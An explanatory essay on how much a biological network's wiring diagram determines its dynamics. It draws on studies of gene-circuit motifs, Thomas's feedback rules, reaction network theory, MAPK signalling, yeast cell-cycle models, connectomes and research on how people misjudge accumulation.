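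A cell can easily produce the difference between C and C′. Mayo, Setty and colleagues (2006), in *Plasticity of the cis-Regulatory Input Function of a Gene*, measured how *E. coli* combines two regulators at the genes for digesting lactose. The normal response is between AND and OR. They made 12 variants of the control region with point mutations where the regulators bind, and found that a few mutations could turn the response into something close to a pure AND gate, a pure OR gate or a switch that follows only one regulator. They found no other gates. The wiring therefore seems to limit the possible responses, but a few changed letters of DNA determine which one occurs.

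All five bi-fan variants settle when the inputs are steady. This follows from the wiring, because the bi-fan has no feedback loop. Once the inputs are constant, X and Y settle, since the cell removes each of them faster when there is more of it. Z and W then have constant inputs and settle too. The same argument works for any network without feedback, however large, provided that each component limits its own amount in this way.

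Other work suggests that wiring matters more for the timing of a response than for its final level. *Mapping Network Motif Tunability and Robustness* (Iadevaia, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2014) compared 12 signalling motifs built around the same core. All 12 were about equally easy to tune to a chosen pair of steady output levels, but they differed much more when the target was one of nine time courses, such as a pulse or a slow decay. The researchers rated the coherent bi-fan as easy to tune for eight of the nine and the plain linear chain for only two. They made only 20 attempts for each combination of motif and time course, so small differences between motifs may not mean much.

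### Every circuit of three genes

Ingram and colleagues studied one motif. *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* (Payne and Wagner, 2015) examined every possible three-gene circuit in a Boolean model. Each gene has a rule that gives its next state, on or off, for each of the circuit's eight possible states. Specifying the rules for all three genes takes 24 binary choices, so there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, circuits. These circuits have 104 different wirings if activation and repression are not distinguished.

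Payne and Wagner defined a function as a starting state paired with the steady state that the circuit reaches from it, or a set of such pairs whose steady states are all different. The number of functions a wiring could perform ranged from 12 to 28,990, with a median of 994. Of the 32,399 possible functions, 77 per cent could be performed by more than one wiring. Fewer wirings could perform functions with several pairs. On average, 89 per cent of the wirings could perform a given function with one pair, but only 42 per cent could perform a given function with two.

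The lowest count, 12, belongs to a ring in which each gene regulates the next, and it can be checked by hand. A positive ring has two steady states, and the circuit reaches each one only by starting there. That gives two single functions and one pair, or three per choice of signs. Four choices of signs make the ring positive, so the total is 12. The four negative rings have no steady state, so they add nothing to the count, although the repressilator is a negative ring. Adding signs to the arrows would distinguish the rings with two steady states from those with none.

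The feed-forward loop has 64 functions, one for each combination of eight starting states and eight steady states. Three genes with no connections at all have the same 64. Counting functions this way considers only the starting state and the steady state, so it misses the delays and accelerations for which biologists value the feed-forward loop.

Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, accepted that one wiring can produce many patterns of gene activity. They instead defined function as the way a circuit's eight states are divided into basins, which are sets of starting states that lead to the same final behaviour, and found that function in this sense is clearly linked to structure. The feed-forward loop has 128 possible sets of rules, and under every one of them all eight states lead to a single steady state. The ring of three genes can have several basins,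 and depending on its rules it can settle into a steady state or repeat a cycle of 2, 3 or 6 steps.

Some of those cycles are artifacts of updating all the genes at the same moment, as with the two mutual inhibitors described earlier. A ring of three genes, each activating the next, has three-step cycles in this model, but if the genes change one at a time, it settles with all of them on or all of them off. Under either kind of updating, the feed-forward loop has one final state and a ring has two or none.

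Ahnert and Fink also compared their measures with the abundance of each wiring in four real networks: two that control animal development, one for signalling in mammalian cells, and a worm's nervous system. Wirings with many basins tended to be rarer than expected by chance. In a list of 13 wirings, the change in their measure of basins from one wiring to the next had a correlation of −0.79 with the change in abundance. This fits the idea that evolution selects against feedback among small groups of genes, but a correlation cannot show why the pattern arose.

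The two papers are therefore compatible. The wiring limits how many final states a circuit can have and whether it can cycle, while the rules determine which states those are. The rules also matter in a real embryo. According to *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, the genes that lay out a fly's body segments form several small circuits with the same regulatory structure. These circuits behave differently because they contain different genes and respond to them with different sensitivity. One circuit can also have more than one function. Jiménez, Cotterell and colleagues (2017), in *A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits*, surveyed model circuits that can switch between two functions even though each function needs all of the genes.

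### Thomas's rules

The biologist René Thomas proposed two rules in the 1980s that connect feedback loops to behaviour. A network needs a positive loop to have more than one steady state, and it needs a negative loop to have a stable oscillation. Mathematicians later proved both. Blanchini, Franco and Giordano, in *A structural classification of candidate oscillatory and multistationary biochemical systems*, built on those proofs under three assumptions:

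- The amounts of the components cannot grow without limit.
- Each link keeps its sign at every level, so a protein that activates a gene when scarce cannot repress it when abundant.
- Each component slows its own accumulation, for example because the cell removes it faster when there is more of it.

The first rule follows from a way of counting steady states. Each steady state is marked +1 or −1 according to the sign of the determinant of the equations linearized there. If the amounts cannot grow without limit, the marks must add up to 1. For the loop between R and E at a signal of 5, the two stable states are marked +1 and the unstable state is marked −1. If a network has no positive loop, every steady state must be marked +1, so there can be only one.

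The second rule is that a network needs a negative loop to oscillate. Without one, when a component rises, any effect that returns to it reinforces the rise. The network therefore lacks the opposing feedback that an oscillation needs to reverse direction.

Blanchini and colleagues illustrate the rules with two genes that regulate each other through their proteins. With the RNAs included, the loop has four steps, and if everything decays at the same speed, disturbances follow the equation

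(s + 1)⁴ = K

where s is the rate at which a disturbance grows, and K is the loop gain, positive for a positive loop and negative for a negative one. In a positive loop, the steady state becomes unstable when K rises above 1, and new steady states appear. In a negative loop, it becomes unstable when K falls below −4, and the network starts to oscillate. The 4 is the figure that the secant criterion gives for four equal steps. Without knowing K, a biologist can tell which of these two changes is possible but not whether it occurs.

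Blanchini and colleagues extend this to larger networks. If every loop is negative, as in the repressilator, a network can lose stability only by starting to oscillate. If every loop is positive, as in the toggle switch of Gardner and colleagues, it can lose stability only by gaining steady states. A network with loops of both kinds, such as the frog egg's MPF system, can lose stability in either way. Blanchini and colleagues note that most realistic networks have both kinds.

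Biologists have sometimes underestimated what a negative loop can do. Isalan (2009), in *Gene networks and liar paradoxes*, writes that researchers long overlooked the oscillations of p53, although more than 20,000 papers have its name in their titles. They had assumed that the loop between p53 and Mdm2 simply stopped p53 from rising too high. Isalan writes that connection diagrams give "a comforting illusion of understanding a system".

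The rules apply to the loops in the equations, and the drawing may not show all of them, as with the two-site protein described earlier. They are also rules about differential equations, so they do not exclude the noise-driven switching that Samoilov and colleagues described.

### Whether the behaviour is likely

Thomas's rules do not specify how often a network with the required loops will switch or oscillate. In *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization*, Prill, Iglesias and Levchenko (2005) estimated this for all 13 patterns of three connected components and all 199 patterns of four. For each pattern, they generated 10,000 linearized versions with random connection signs and strengths, and recorded the share that returned to the steady state without oscillating.

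Every pattern without a feedback loop scored 1. Patterns with a single loop of two components scored about 0.4, and those with longer loops or more loops scored about 0.2 or less. Among patterns with the same number of links, the high-scoring ones were more common than expected in the gene networks of *E. coli*, yeast and the fruit fly, in a signalling network and in a worm's nervous system. Prill and colleagues suggest that evolution favoured these patterns because random changes in the strength of a link are unlikely to destabilize them.

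Stability alone cannot explain which motifs are common. The feed-forward loop has eight versions that differ in the signs of their links, and all eight have a stability score of 1, yet only two are abundant in *E. coli* and yeast. Scores below 1 depend on the range of link strengths that the researchers sampled. If the links were weaker than the rates of decay, for instance, patterns with feedback loops would score higher.

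Whether connections are positive (activating) or negative (inhibiting) also affects how likely a network is to settle or oscillate. McDonald, Waterbury and colleagues (2008), in *Activating and inhibiting connections in biological network dynamics*, simulated five known wirings with random connection strengths. The two daily clocks, from the fruit fly and the plant *Arabidopsis*, oscillated in more than 95 per cent of trials. The three signalling pathways settled in 80 per cent of trials. Two of these pathways have no feedback loops and always settled, while the third, which responds to nerve growth factor, settled about half the time. When McDonald and colleagues made all the connections in the fruit fly's clock positive, the share of trials that settled rose from about 1 per cent to 18 per cent.

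That last figure is a reason to be cautious about the others. A network whose connections are all positive has no negative loop, so by Thomas's rule it should have no stable oscillation, yet 82 per cent of the trials failed to settle. This is probably because the model updates every component simultaneously, as the Boolean models do. The updating, as well as the wiring, may therefore contribute to the high share of oscillating trials for the real clocks.

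### Diagrams of chemical reactions

A wiring diagram of a chemical reaction network shows which molecules combine and what they turn into, as well as activation and inhibition. Chemical reaction network theory uses this information and, according to *Emergence of Switch-Like Behavior in a Large Family of Simple Biochemical Networks*, gives conditions for the existence, number and stability of steady states in models that use the law of mass action.

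Feinberg's deficiency-zero theorem is one of the main results of chemical reaction network theory. The theory calls whatever stands at one end of a reaction arrow, such as L + R, a complex. To apply the theorem, a biologist calculates the network's deficiency, which is the number of complexes minus the number of separate groups of complexes that the arrows join together, minus the number of independent reactions. The count of independent reactions leaves out any whose net effect is a combination of the others.

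Suppose a signalling molecule L binds a receptor R to form C, the cell phosphorylates C to make D, and D falls apart into L and R again, losing its phosphate:

L + R → C → D → L + R

There are three complexes, L + R, C and D, and the arrows join them into one group. The third reaction undoes the first two, so only two reactions are independent. The deficiency is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0.

The theorem also requires that wherever arrows lead from one complex to another, some path leads back, which is true here. It then guarantees that, for any rate constants and any fixed totals of L and R, there is exactly one steady state with every component present, that this state is stable, and that the network cannot sustain an oscillation.

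This example is small enough to check directly. Let x be the amount of receptor that is bound, as either C or D, and let k1, k2 and k3 be the constants of the three reactions in order. If the total amounts of L and R are both 1, the steady state satisfies

k1·(1 − x)² = x·k2·k3/(k2 + k3)

As x rises from 0 to 1, the left side falls to zero and the right side rises from zero, so they are equal exactly once. If all three constants are 1, half of the receptor is bound. If D falls apart 100 times more slowly, about 91 per cent is bound. Changing the constants changes how much receptor is bound but cannot create a second steady state. Adding phosphorylation steps to the chain does not change this, because each step adds one complex and one independent reaction, so the deficiency stays at zero.

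Most signalling networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. An ordinary one-site phosphorylation cycle, for example, has six complexes in two groups and three independent reactions, so its deficiency is 1 and the theorem does not apply. The cycle still cannot be bistable, so failing the conditions does not show that a network is a switch.

### Similar enzyme diagrams

Small differences in how an enzyme binds can change what a network is capable of. Suppose a cell takes in a substance X at a constant speed of 3 and loses it by leakage at 0.2·X, while an enzyme converts the rest into a product. If the enzyme follows the Michaelis–Menten law with a top speed of 10 and a Km of 1, the steady state satisfies

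3 = 0.2·X + 10·X/(1 + X)

Both terms on the right increase with X, so there is only one steady state, at X = 0.41, and no choice of constants would give a second one.

Now suppose that an enzyme already holding one molecule of X can pick up another and is then stuck until it lets go. With a suitable strength of binding, the equation becomes

3 = 0.2·X + 10·X/(1 + X + X²)

This equation has three solutions, at X = 0.52, 2.69 and 10.8. The first and last are stable and the middle one is unstable, so the network is a switch. When X is abundant, it occupies the enzyme and slows its own removal, which creates a positive feedback loop from X to itself. The usual wiring diagram for both networks is an arrow from X to the product with the enzyme written beside it.

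For larger networks, biologists use software. According to *A mathematical model captures the role of adenyl cyclase Cyr1*, Craciun and colleagues provided the conditions for a network to have several steady states, and a free program now tests for them. The paper applies this program to a model of 29 reactions in *Candida albicans*, a yeast that can change from round cells to long filaments. The rate constants were unknown, but the program indicated that the network could have several steady states, which makes a switch possible. Otero-Muras, Banga and Alonso (2012) point out in *Characterizing Multistationarity Regimes in Biochemical Reaction Networks* that building a working switch also requires finding the conditions under which the two steady states exist.

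The same limitation applies to chemistry outside the cell. *Bistable Functions and Signaling Motifs in Systems Chemistry* (2025) describes networks of molecules that copy themselves without enzymes. These networks can be bistable when the experimenter keeps them away from chemical equilibrium, but the researchers had to map the starting conditions and reaction constants under which this happens.

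A negative result can be more useful, because it can reveal a missing reaction. *A framework for deriving analytic steady states of biochemical reaction networks* describes a synthetic toggle switch that uses dCas9, a protein that short RNAs guide to particular genes to block them. Experiments had shown that the switch was bistable, but analysis showed that the reactions in the model could not produce bistability. The researchers found that they could explain the bistability if dCas9 also bound to DNA sites that did not match its guide RNA.

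### What topology settles

The first four rows of the table apply to differential-equation models that have a constant signal and meet the three assumptions listed under Thomas's rules. The loops in these rows are those in the linearized equations, including any missing from the wiring diagram.

| Wiring | Certain | Possible | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback loops | one stable steady state | delays, pulses, adaptation | several steady states, sustained oscillation |
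| Only positive loops | at least one steady state | graded response or switch | stable oscillation |
| Only negative loops | exactly one steady state | settling, oscillation, adaptation | several steady states |
| Positive and negative loops | at least one steady state | any of these behaviours | none of these behaviours |
| Mass-action reactions with deficiency zero and a path back from every complex | one stable steady state for given totals | a different level for each set of constants | several steady states for the same totals, sustained oscillation |

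## Measuring what the diagram does not record

Wiring alone determines very little about how a network with both positive and negative loops behaves, and a model shows only what the network could do with each set of constants. To find out what the network does in a cell, biologists have to measure its components over time, disturb it by known amounts, fit the model to the results, and test the model on experiments not used in the fit.

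### Following single cells

How often biologists take measurements can change what they see. After DNA damage, cells activate an enzyme called ATM. Researchers who measured active ATM frequently during the first hour saw it peak within 5 minutes and then slowly decline. Others measured it every hour for ten hours and found that it rose and fell repeatedly. According to Purvis and Lahav, that finding led to a new model of how cells control ATM and p53 when their DNA breaks.

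Averaging over many cells can also mislead, as it did with the repressilator. Early measurements of p53 after DNA damage used pooled extracts and showed oscillations that died away. Researchers who filmed individual cells saw pulses of a fixed height and length. The cells produced different numbers of pulses and drifted out of step. Suppose that every cell makes one pulse, half make a second and a quarter make a third. The average then peaks at 100, 50 and 25 per cent of a pulse's height, although no cell makes a smaller pulse. A modeller who fitted the average would choose constants that make the network settle, even though the individual cells were pulsing.

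As with the genetic toggle switch, an average can hide a sudden change. In a dying cell, caspases cut up their targets quickly, but the delay before they start varies from cell to cell, so a pooled sample shows a gradual increase in cut protein. Filming cells can also mislead, because researchers usually have to attach a fluorescent tag to the protein, and the tag may alter the behaviour they want to observe. Purvis and Lahav recommend checking that the cell makes and destroys the tagged protein at the same rates as the natural one.

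A protein's time course may accompany an outcome without causing it, because a stimulus that changes the timing of one protein usually changes other things too. Researchers tested whether sustained p53 makes cells stop dividing permanently by using Nutlin-3, a drug that stops Mdm2 from marking p53 for destruction. Radiation normally causes pulses of p53, but timed doses of the drug kept its level high, and more cells stopped dividing permanently. The damage was of the same kind with and without the drug, so the difference probably came from the timing of p53, although the drug could have had other effects.

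### Working out links from perturbations

A biologist can test how strongly one protein acts on another by reducing the first and measuring the change in the second. In a network with feedback, that change can include indirect effects that pass through other components. Sontag, Kiyatkin and Kholodenko (2004) point out in *Inferring dynamic architecture of cellular networks using time series of gene expression* that observing one component's direct effect on another in an intact cell is practically impossible, because every experiment produces a response of the whole network. Modular response analysis, which Kholodenko and colleagues published in 2002, calculates the direct effects from those responses.

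Take a chain in which Raf activates MEK and MEK activates ERK, and suppose that ERK inhibits Raf. For illustration, let a 1 per cent rise in Raf raise MEK by 1 per cent, a 1 per cent rise in MEK raise ERK by 1 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in ERK lower Raf by 0.5 per cent. The experimenter does not know these numbers. Two experiments, each of which would cut one protein's activity by 30 per cent if nothing else changed, give these results once the network has settled:

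| Experiment | Change in Raf | Change in MEK | Change in ERK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce ERK | +10% | +10% | −20% |
| Reduce MEK | +10% | −20% | −20% |

It looks as if MEK and ERK both inhibit Raf. To separate them, the experimenter writes the change in Raf as the sum of two direct effects:

change in Raf = a·(change in MEK) + b·(change in ERK)

The two experiments give 10 = 10a − 20b and 10 = −20a − 20b. Subtracting these equations gives a = 0, so b = −0.5. MEK therefore has no direct effect on Raf, and ERK inhibits Raf with the strength assumed at the start. An experiment that reduced Raf directly would not help here, because the equation does not include that cause of the change in Raf, but it would be needed to find what acts on MEK and ERK. With steady-state data, the experimenter therefore has to disturb every component at least once, though the size of each disturbance need not be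 known.

The method treats a group of proteins as one module, and the links it finds may run through proteins that nobody measured. Steady-state measurements give the strengths of links but not their speeds, and whether the Goodwin loop oscillated could depend on those speeds. For example, components with the equations dX/dt = S − X and dX/dt = 100·(S − X) settle at the same level, but the second gets there a hundred times faster.

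Sontag and colleagues showed how to recover the speeds from time courses. The experimenter measures every component at successive times, with and without each disturbance, and solves a similar set of equations for the rates of change. The method requires as many independent disturbances as there are components, but they can all act on a single component, which helps when some proteins are hard to manipulate. They tested the method on simulated data and left open how well it works with experimental noise.

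### One cascade, two growth factors

Santos, Verveer and Bastiaens (2007), in *Growth factor-induced MAPK network topology shapes Erk response determining PC-12 cell fate*, applied modular response analysis to a real version of this chain in PC-12 cells, which come from a tumour of the rat adrenal gland. Epidermal growth factor (EGF) makes these cells divide, while nerve growth factor (NGF) makes them differentiate, flattening and growing extensions like those of nerve cells. Both growth factors activate Raf, MEK and ERK, but ERK activity soon fades with EGF and lasts with NGF.

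Santos and colleagues reduced Raf, MEK and ERK in turn with small interfering RNAs, which stop a cell from making a chosen protein. Each has two forms in these cells, so they targeted both forms together to prevent one from standing in for the other. They then added a growth factor and measured the active forms of all three proteins. The table gives the ranges they calculated for four of the six possible links, as the percentage change in the second protein for a 1 per cent change in the first:

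| Link | EGF, 5 minutes | NGF, 5 minutes | NGF, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raf to MEK | 0.78 to 1.52 | 1.01 to 3.02 | 2.97 to 9.11 |
| MEK to ERK | 0.88 to 1.10 | 0.47 to 1.59 | 0.20 to 0.98 |
| ERK to MEK | −0.79 to −0.07 | −1.41 to −0.17 | −5.85 to −1.59 |
| ERK to Raf | −0.88 to −0.32 | 0.16 to 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.43 |

The link from ERK to Raf is negative with EGF and positive with NGF. The range for each estimate covers only 68 per cent of the estimated uncertainty, but Santos and colleagues put the probability that they had the sign right at 0.96 for EGF and above 0.99 for NGF. A separate experiment supports the positive link. When they used a drug to stop MEK from activating ERK, Raf no longer stayed active after NGF.

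The sizes of the links are less certain than their signs. The method assumes small disturbances around a steady state, but some measured activities fell by about 90 per cent. The cells were also not at a true steady state 5 minutes after EGF, because ERK activity was at its peak and about to fall.

To see whether the positive loop produces a switch, Santos and colleagues measured active ERK in about 100,000 individual cells at each dose of EGF or NGF. ERK activity rose gradually with the dose of EGF. Above a threshold dose of NGF, the cells split into a low-activity group and a high-activity group, with few in between. Purvis and Lahav caution that such a split is not conclusive evidence of a switch, because simulations show that graded responses can sometimes produce two groups as well.

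Santos and colleagues therefore tested for hysteresis. After 10 minutes of stimulation, they added antibodies that neutralize the growth factor. ERK activity dropped to almost nothing in the cells that had received EGF, but 38 per cent of it remained in those that had received NGF. NGF receptors already inside the cell might still have been signalling, so the team also blocked the receptor with a drug. About 40 per cent of the activity remained when they added the drug after 12 minutes, but the activity did not last when they added it after 3 minutes, before ERK was fully active. ERK activity in the NGF-treated cells therefore depended on past as well as current stimulation, as it would in a switch.

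They then tried to exchange the two responses:

- With NGF and a drug that inhibits protein kinase C (PKC), ERK activity became brief, and the cells began to divide instead of differentiating.
- With EGF and a drug that activates PKC, ERK activity lasted, and the cells differentiated. The PKC activator did not make cells differentiate by itself.
- With EGF and less of RKIP, a protein that keeps Raf from activating MEK, ERK activity also lasted and the cells differentiated.

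Santos and colleagues concluded that each growth factor gives the network a different topology. One could also say that the wiring is the same in both cases and that PKC and RKIP, which a diagram of Raf, MEK and ERK leaves out, set the strength and sign of the feedback. Santos and colleagues suggest a mechanism of this kind, in which PKC removes RKIP from Raf so that ERK can phosphorylate Raf and activate it further. Either way, a biologist with a diagram of the three proteins would need to know which growth factor was present to predict what the cell does.

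Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2015) later tracked ERK in single cells with a fluorescent sensor. Their paper, *Frequency modulation of ERK activation dynamics rewires cell fate*, reports that both growth factors produced brief responses in some cells and lasting ones in others. The links that Santos and colleagues calculated from pooled extracts are therefore averages over cells that may not all behave alike. Ryu and colleagues also fitted a model that predicts which timed pulses of growth factor will redirect the cells' fate. *Temporal perturbation of ERK dynamics reveals network architecture of FGF2/MAPK signaling* reports a different mixture of responses for a third growth factor, FGF2, and explains it by a simple negative feedback inside the cell and competition for binding outside it.

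The lasting response may not need a true switch either. In *Sampling-based Bayesian approaches reveal the importance of quasi-bistable behavior*, Jensch, Thomaseth and Radde (2017) question the common belief that it does. They point to networks that act much like a switch without strictly having two stable states.

### The budding-yeast model

Most modellers work with far more than three components. Budding yeast is a favourite subject because biologists know its cell-cycle machinery in more detail than any other organism's. In *Integrative Analysis of Cell Cycle Control in Budding Yeast*, Chen, Calzone and colleagues (2004) turned the agreed wiring diagram into rate equations and compared the results with mutant strains that geneticists had already described. To simulate a strain that lacks a gene, a modeller sets the production of its protein to zero and keeps the other constants the same.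 Mutants are a demanding test because changing a constant to improve the match for one strain may worsen it for another.

The model agreed with 120 of 131 mutants (92 per cent), according to Virginia Tech's *Budding Yeast Model*, the website that accompanies the paper. It also came close to the cycle times of normal cells. A newborn daughter cell completes its cycle in 97.5 minutes in experiments and 101.2 minutes in the model, and a mother cell takes 81 minutes in experiments and 80 in the model. The amounts of protein fit less well. Relative to the proteins Cln1 and Cln2, the model has almost three times as much of the inhibitor Sic1 as experimenters measured.

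Some of the model's failures suggested specific things to check. Virginia Tech's *Problems with the model* describes a mutant that grows slowly and buds at a small size, whereas the simulated cell grows at the normal rate and buds at the normal size. The suggested cause is a missing arrow, by which the protein Cdh1 would promote the destruction of something that starts the cycle. Another mutant dies on glucose but lives on galactose, while the simulated one lives on both. The modellers had assumed that the protein Clb1 could fully replace Clb2, which may be wrong. In a third case the real cells live but the simulated ones die, because the model separates the chromosomes 1.5 minutes after it divides the nucleus. The modellers suspected their constants or their rule for deciding when a simulated cell is dead.

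Chen and colleagues chose the model's constants to suit these mutants, so the figure of 92 per cent measures how well the model fits known evidence. That is easier than predicting new evidence. The same is true of the later version in *A Model of Yeast Cell-Cycle Regulation* (Laomettachit, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which matched 125 of 133 mutants. A computer search for better constants did not improve the fit. *Modeling the START transition in the budding yeast cell cycle* reports fitting 95 per cent of more than 200 mutants, and lists its predictions separately, marking those that experiments have confirmed or contradicted.

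Many of these comparisons also test only whether a cell lives or dies, which a model can predict correctly even if its rates are wrong. *Stochastic Boolean model of normal and aberrant cell cycles in budding yeast* accounted for 40 mutants, or 83 per cent of those it simulated. The strains were different, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that on/off rules can explain many of the outcomes.

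A stronger test is to predict how mutants that nobody has made will behave. Adames, Schuck and colleagues (2015) did this for the step at which a yeast cell commits to dividing, in *Experimental testing of a new integrated model of the budding yeast Start*. They simulated combinations of mutations that were not in the literature, then built the strains and compared them with the simulations. Some of the results led them to change the model again. Those strains could then no longer serve as an independent test, so the next version needed new ones.

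### Many sets of constants fit

A modeller can read off every quantity in a simulation at every moment, and can remove one process and run the simulation again, as Novak and Tyson did when they held cyclin constant in their frog-egg model. This makes a simulation easier to understand than the cell, although one with dozens of constants can still be hard to follow, and a model that merely reproduced the cell's behaviour would explain little.

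The more serious objection is that many sets of constants fit the same data but may make different predictions. For this reason, *Analyzing the Functional Properties of the Creatine Kinase System* calls it dangerous to fit a model once and trust its predictions.

Suppose a cell makes R at a rate of k1·S and removes it at a rate of k2·R, so R settles at k1·S/k2. An experimenter finds that R settles at 2 when S is 1. The data fit k1 = 2 and k2 = 1, but also k1 = 200 and k2 = 100, because they determine only the ratio of the constants. That ratio is enough to predict that R will settle at 6 when S is 3, but not to predict how long this will take. R covers half the distance in 0.69 time units if k2 is 1 and in 0.007 if k2 is 100.

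Measuring the constants directly could give a worse prediction. If the experimenter knew each only to within a factor of 2, k1 could be anywhere from 1 to 4 and k2 from 0.5 to 2, so the predicted level at S = 3 could be anywhere from 1.5 to 24.

Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, found the same pattern in much larger models. They took 17 published models, with between about ten and more than 200 constants each, and calculated how much the time courses change when the constants change. A few combinations of constants, which they call stiff, have a large effect, while others, which they call sloppy, have almost none. In the example, the ratio of k1 to k2 is stiff and their common size is sloppy. In all but one of the 17 models, the constants could move more than 1,000 times as far in the sloppiest direction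 as in the stiffest for the same change in behaviour. The 17 included Chen and colleagues' yeast model and a model of the frog egg's cell cycle.

More data of the same kind would not remove the problem. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how precisely the constants in each model could be estimated from 100 data points per constant, each with an error of 10 per cent, if the model were exactly right. For most of the models, the upper limit on many constants would still be more than twice the lower limit.

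A model can still make precise predictions when its constants are uncertain, as in a model of growth-factor signalling in PC-12 cells. Brown and colleagues fitted its 48 constants to 68 data points from 14 experiments, which left every constant uncertain by more than a factor of 50. Yet all the sets of constants consistent with the data gave nearly the same prediction of how ERK would respond to EGF if a drug blocked another enzyme, PI3K. Experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions.

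Gutenkunst and colleagues found that measuring the constants one by one would predict as well as fitting them together only if all 24 constants that affect the prediction were known to within about 25 per cent. For about 18 of the 24, knowing that one constant only to within a thousandfold range would make the prediction useless, even if the other 23 were known precisely. They recommend fitting all the constants together to measurements of the whole network, and reporting the spread of predictions across every set of constants that fits.

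Gutenkunst and colleagues examined the predictions of only one of the 17 models in detail, although *A kinetic mathematical model of comprehensive iron metabolism* credits all of them with well-constrained and valid predictions. Gutenkunst's group also set aside uncertainty about the wiring, and noted that one modelled pathway with adjusted constants can stand in for two real ones. Running every set of constants for the wrong mechanism, such as the gene loop once proposed for the cyanobacterial clock, could give a narrow range of wrong answers.

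### Mapped nervous systems

Nervous systems are another test of how much wiring alone can explain, because researchers have traced nearly every connection in a few small animals. The resulting map, called a connectome, lists the neurons and the synapses, the contacts where one neuron signals to another. It contains little information about how strongly a synapse acts or how quickly a neuron responds.

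The oldest complete wiring diagram of a nervous system is that of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated single neurons with light while recording activity across the worm's head, and measured the effect of one neuron on another for more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from the predictions of models based on the anatomy, partly because neurons also release signalling molecules that reach other neurons without a synapse. In mutant worms that release fewer of these molecules, some of the responses disappeared. The measured effects also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

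Even a correct wiring diagram does not give the circuit's constants. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, modelled the circuit that drives a rhythm in the stomach of lobsters and crabs. They kept the wiring of their three model neurons fixed and varied the strengths of the synapses and the electrical properties of the neurons in more than 20 million versions. About 2 per cent, or some 450,000, produced a rhythm within the range recorded in real animals, and their constants differed widely. A biologist therefore could not have predicted the rhythm from the wiring alone, since most versions did not produce it, or worked out the constants from a recording of a normal rhythm.

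Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network of 64 types of neuron from the connectome of the fruit fly's motion-detecting circuit. The connectome gave the connections and the numbers of synapses. They added a simple equation for each neuron, with 734 unknown constants in total, and found values for these by training the network to detect movement in videos. They did not fit it to recordings from flies, so they could use recordings as an independent test, and its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The assumption that this circuit exists to detect motion therefore supplied much of the information that would otherwise have to come from fitting to recordings.

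In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) added much less. They simulated almost the whole adult brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and gave every neuron the same electrical properties. They used a prediction of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others, and set the strength of all the synapses with a single adjustable number. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model's activity pointed to neurons that help the fly begin feeding, and about 90 per cent of the predictions they could check were correct. Most of these predictions concerned which neurons respond or which ones a behaviour needs. Such results, like whether a yeast mutant lives or dies, probably depend less on exact constants than the timing of a rhythm does.

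Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much a modeller has to add to a wiring diagram to predict a network's activity. They simulated a network to stand in for the brain, then trained a second one with the same connections but unknown properties for each neuron. When they trained the second network only to perform the same task, it often succeeded with different internal activity. When they also trained it to match the activity of a small subset of the neurons, the rest usually came to match too. The number of neurons they had to record depended mainly on how many independent patterns of activity the network produced, and much less on its size. Modellers can also use their theory to choose which neurons to record first. In these tests the connections were exactly right and every neuron followed the model's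 equations. Modellers of the worm cannot assume that both conditions hold.

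## How people misjudge change over time from static pictures

Someone who has measured all the strengths and speeds that a wiring diagram leaves out may still fail to work out what the network does. Psychologists have studied this difficulty by giving people complete information about simple systems and asking what happens next. Most of these systems were simpler than the loop between R and E, with one quantity, one process adding to it, one process removing it and no feedback.

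### Judging an amount from its inflow and outflow

Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub Dynamics*, tested students at the MIT Sloan School of Management, more than half of whom had studied engineering, computing, mathematics or science. The students saw a graph of the water running into and out of a bathtub and had to draw a graph of the amount of water in it. The tub started with 100 litres. Water drained out at a constant 50 litres a second and ran in at a rate that alternated every four seconds between 75 and 25 litres a second. The tub therefore fills to 200 litres, empties back to 100 and repeats. The average score was 77 per cent, and a fifth of the students did not show the water rising when more was coming in than going out.

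When the inflow changed gradually instead of jumping, the average score fell to 48 per cent. Only 28 per cent of the students matched the steepness of their curve to the difference between inflow and outflow. One student with a doctorate in physics wrote down the correct equations and then drew a curve unrelated to the right answer.

Every rate equation in a network model has the same structure as the bathtub. The amount of a protein is the water, production is the tap and removal is the drain.

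To investigate the cause of these errors, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a shop in each of 30 minutes. Nearly all could read the graph, with 96 per cent finding the minute when the most people entered and 95 per cent the minute when the most people left. But only 44 per cent could tell when the shop was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest. Neither question needs arithmetic. The shop fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest at minute 13, where the two lines cross. The most common mistake, made by 29 per cent, was to choose minute 8, when the gap between the lines was widest.

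Perhaps the graph was too complicated, or the wrong kind of picture. Cronin and colleagues therefore gave a later class a simpler version, with only 12 minutes of data, in one of four formats:

| Format | Correct on when the shop was fullest | Correct on when it was emptiest |
|---|---|---|
| Original line graph, 30 minutes | 44% | 31% |
| Line graph, 12 minutes | 52% | 41% |
| Bar graph, 12 minutes | 69% | 55% |
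| Table of numbers, 12 minutes | 54% | 45% |
| Written description, 12 minutes | 47% | 42% |

They concluded that the display was not the cause. The bar graph did best, but with about 64 students in each group, its lead over the line graph was not statistically significant, so a modest benefit remains possible. They also replaced the shop with a bathtub or the distance between two cars, and again found no significant difference. With 13 to 18 people in each group, that test could have detected only a large effect.

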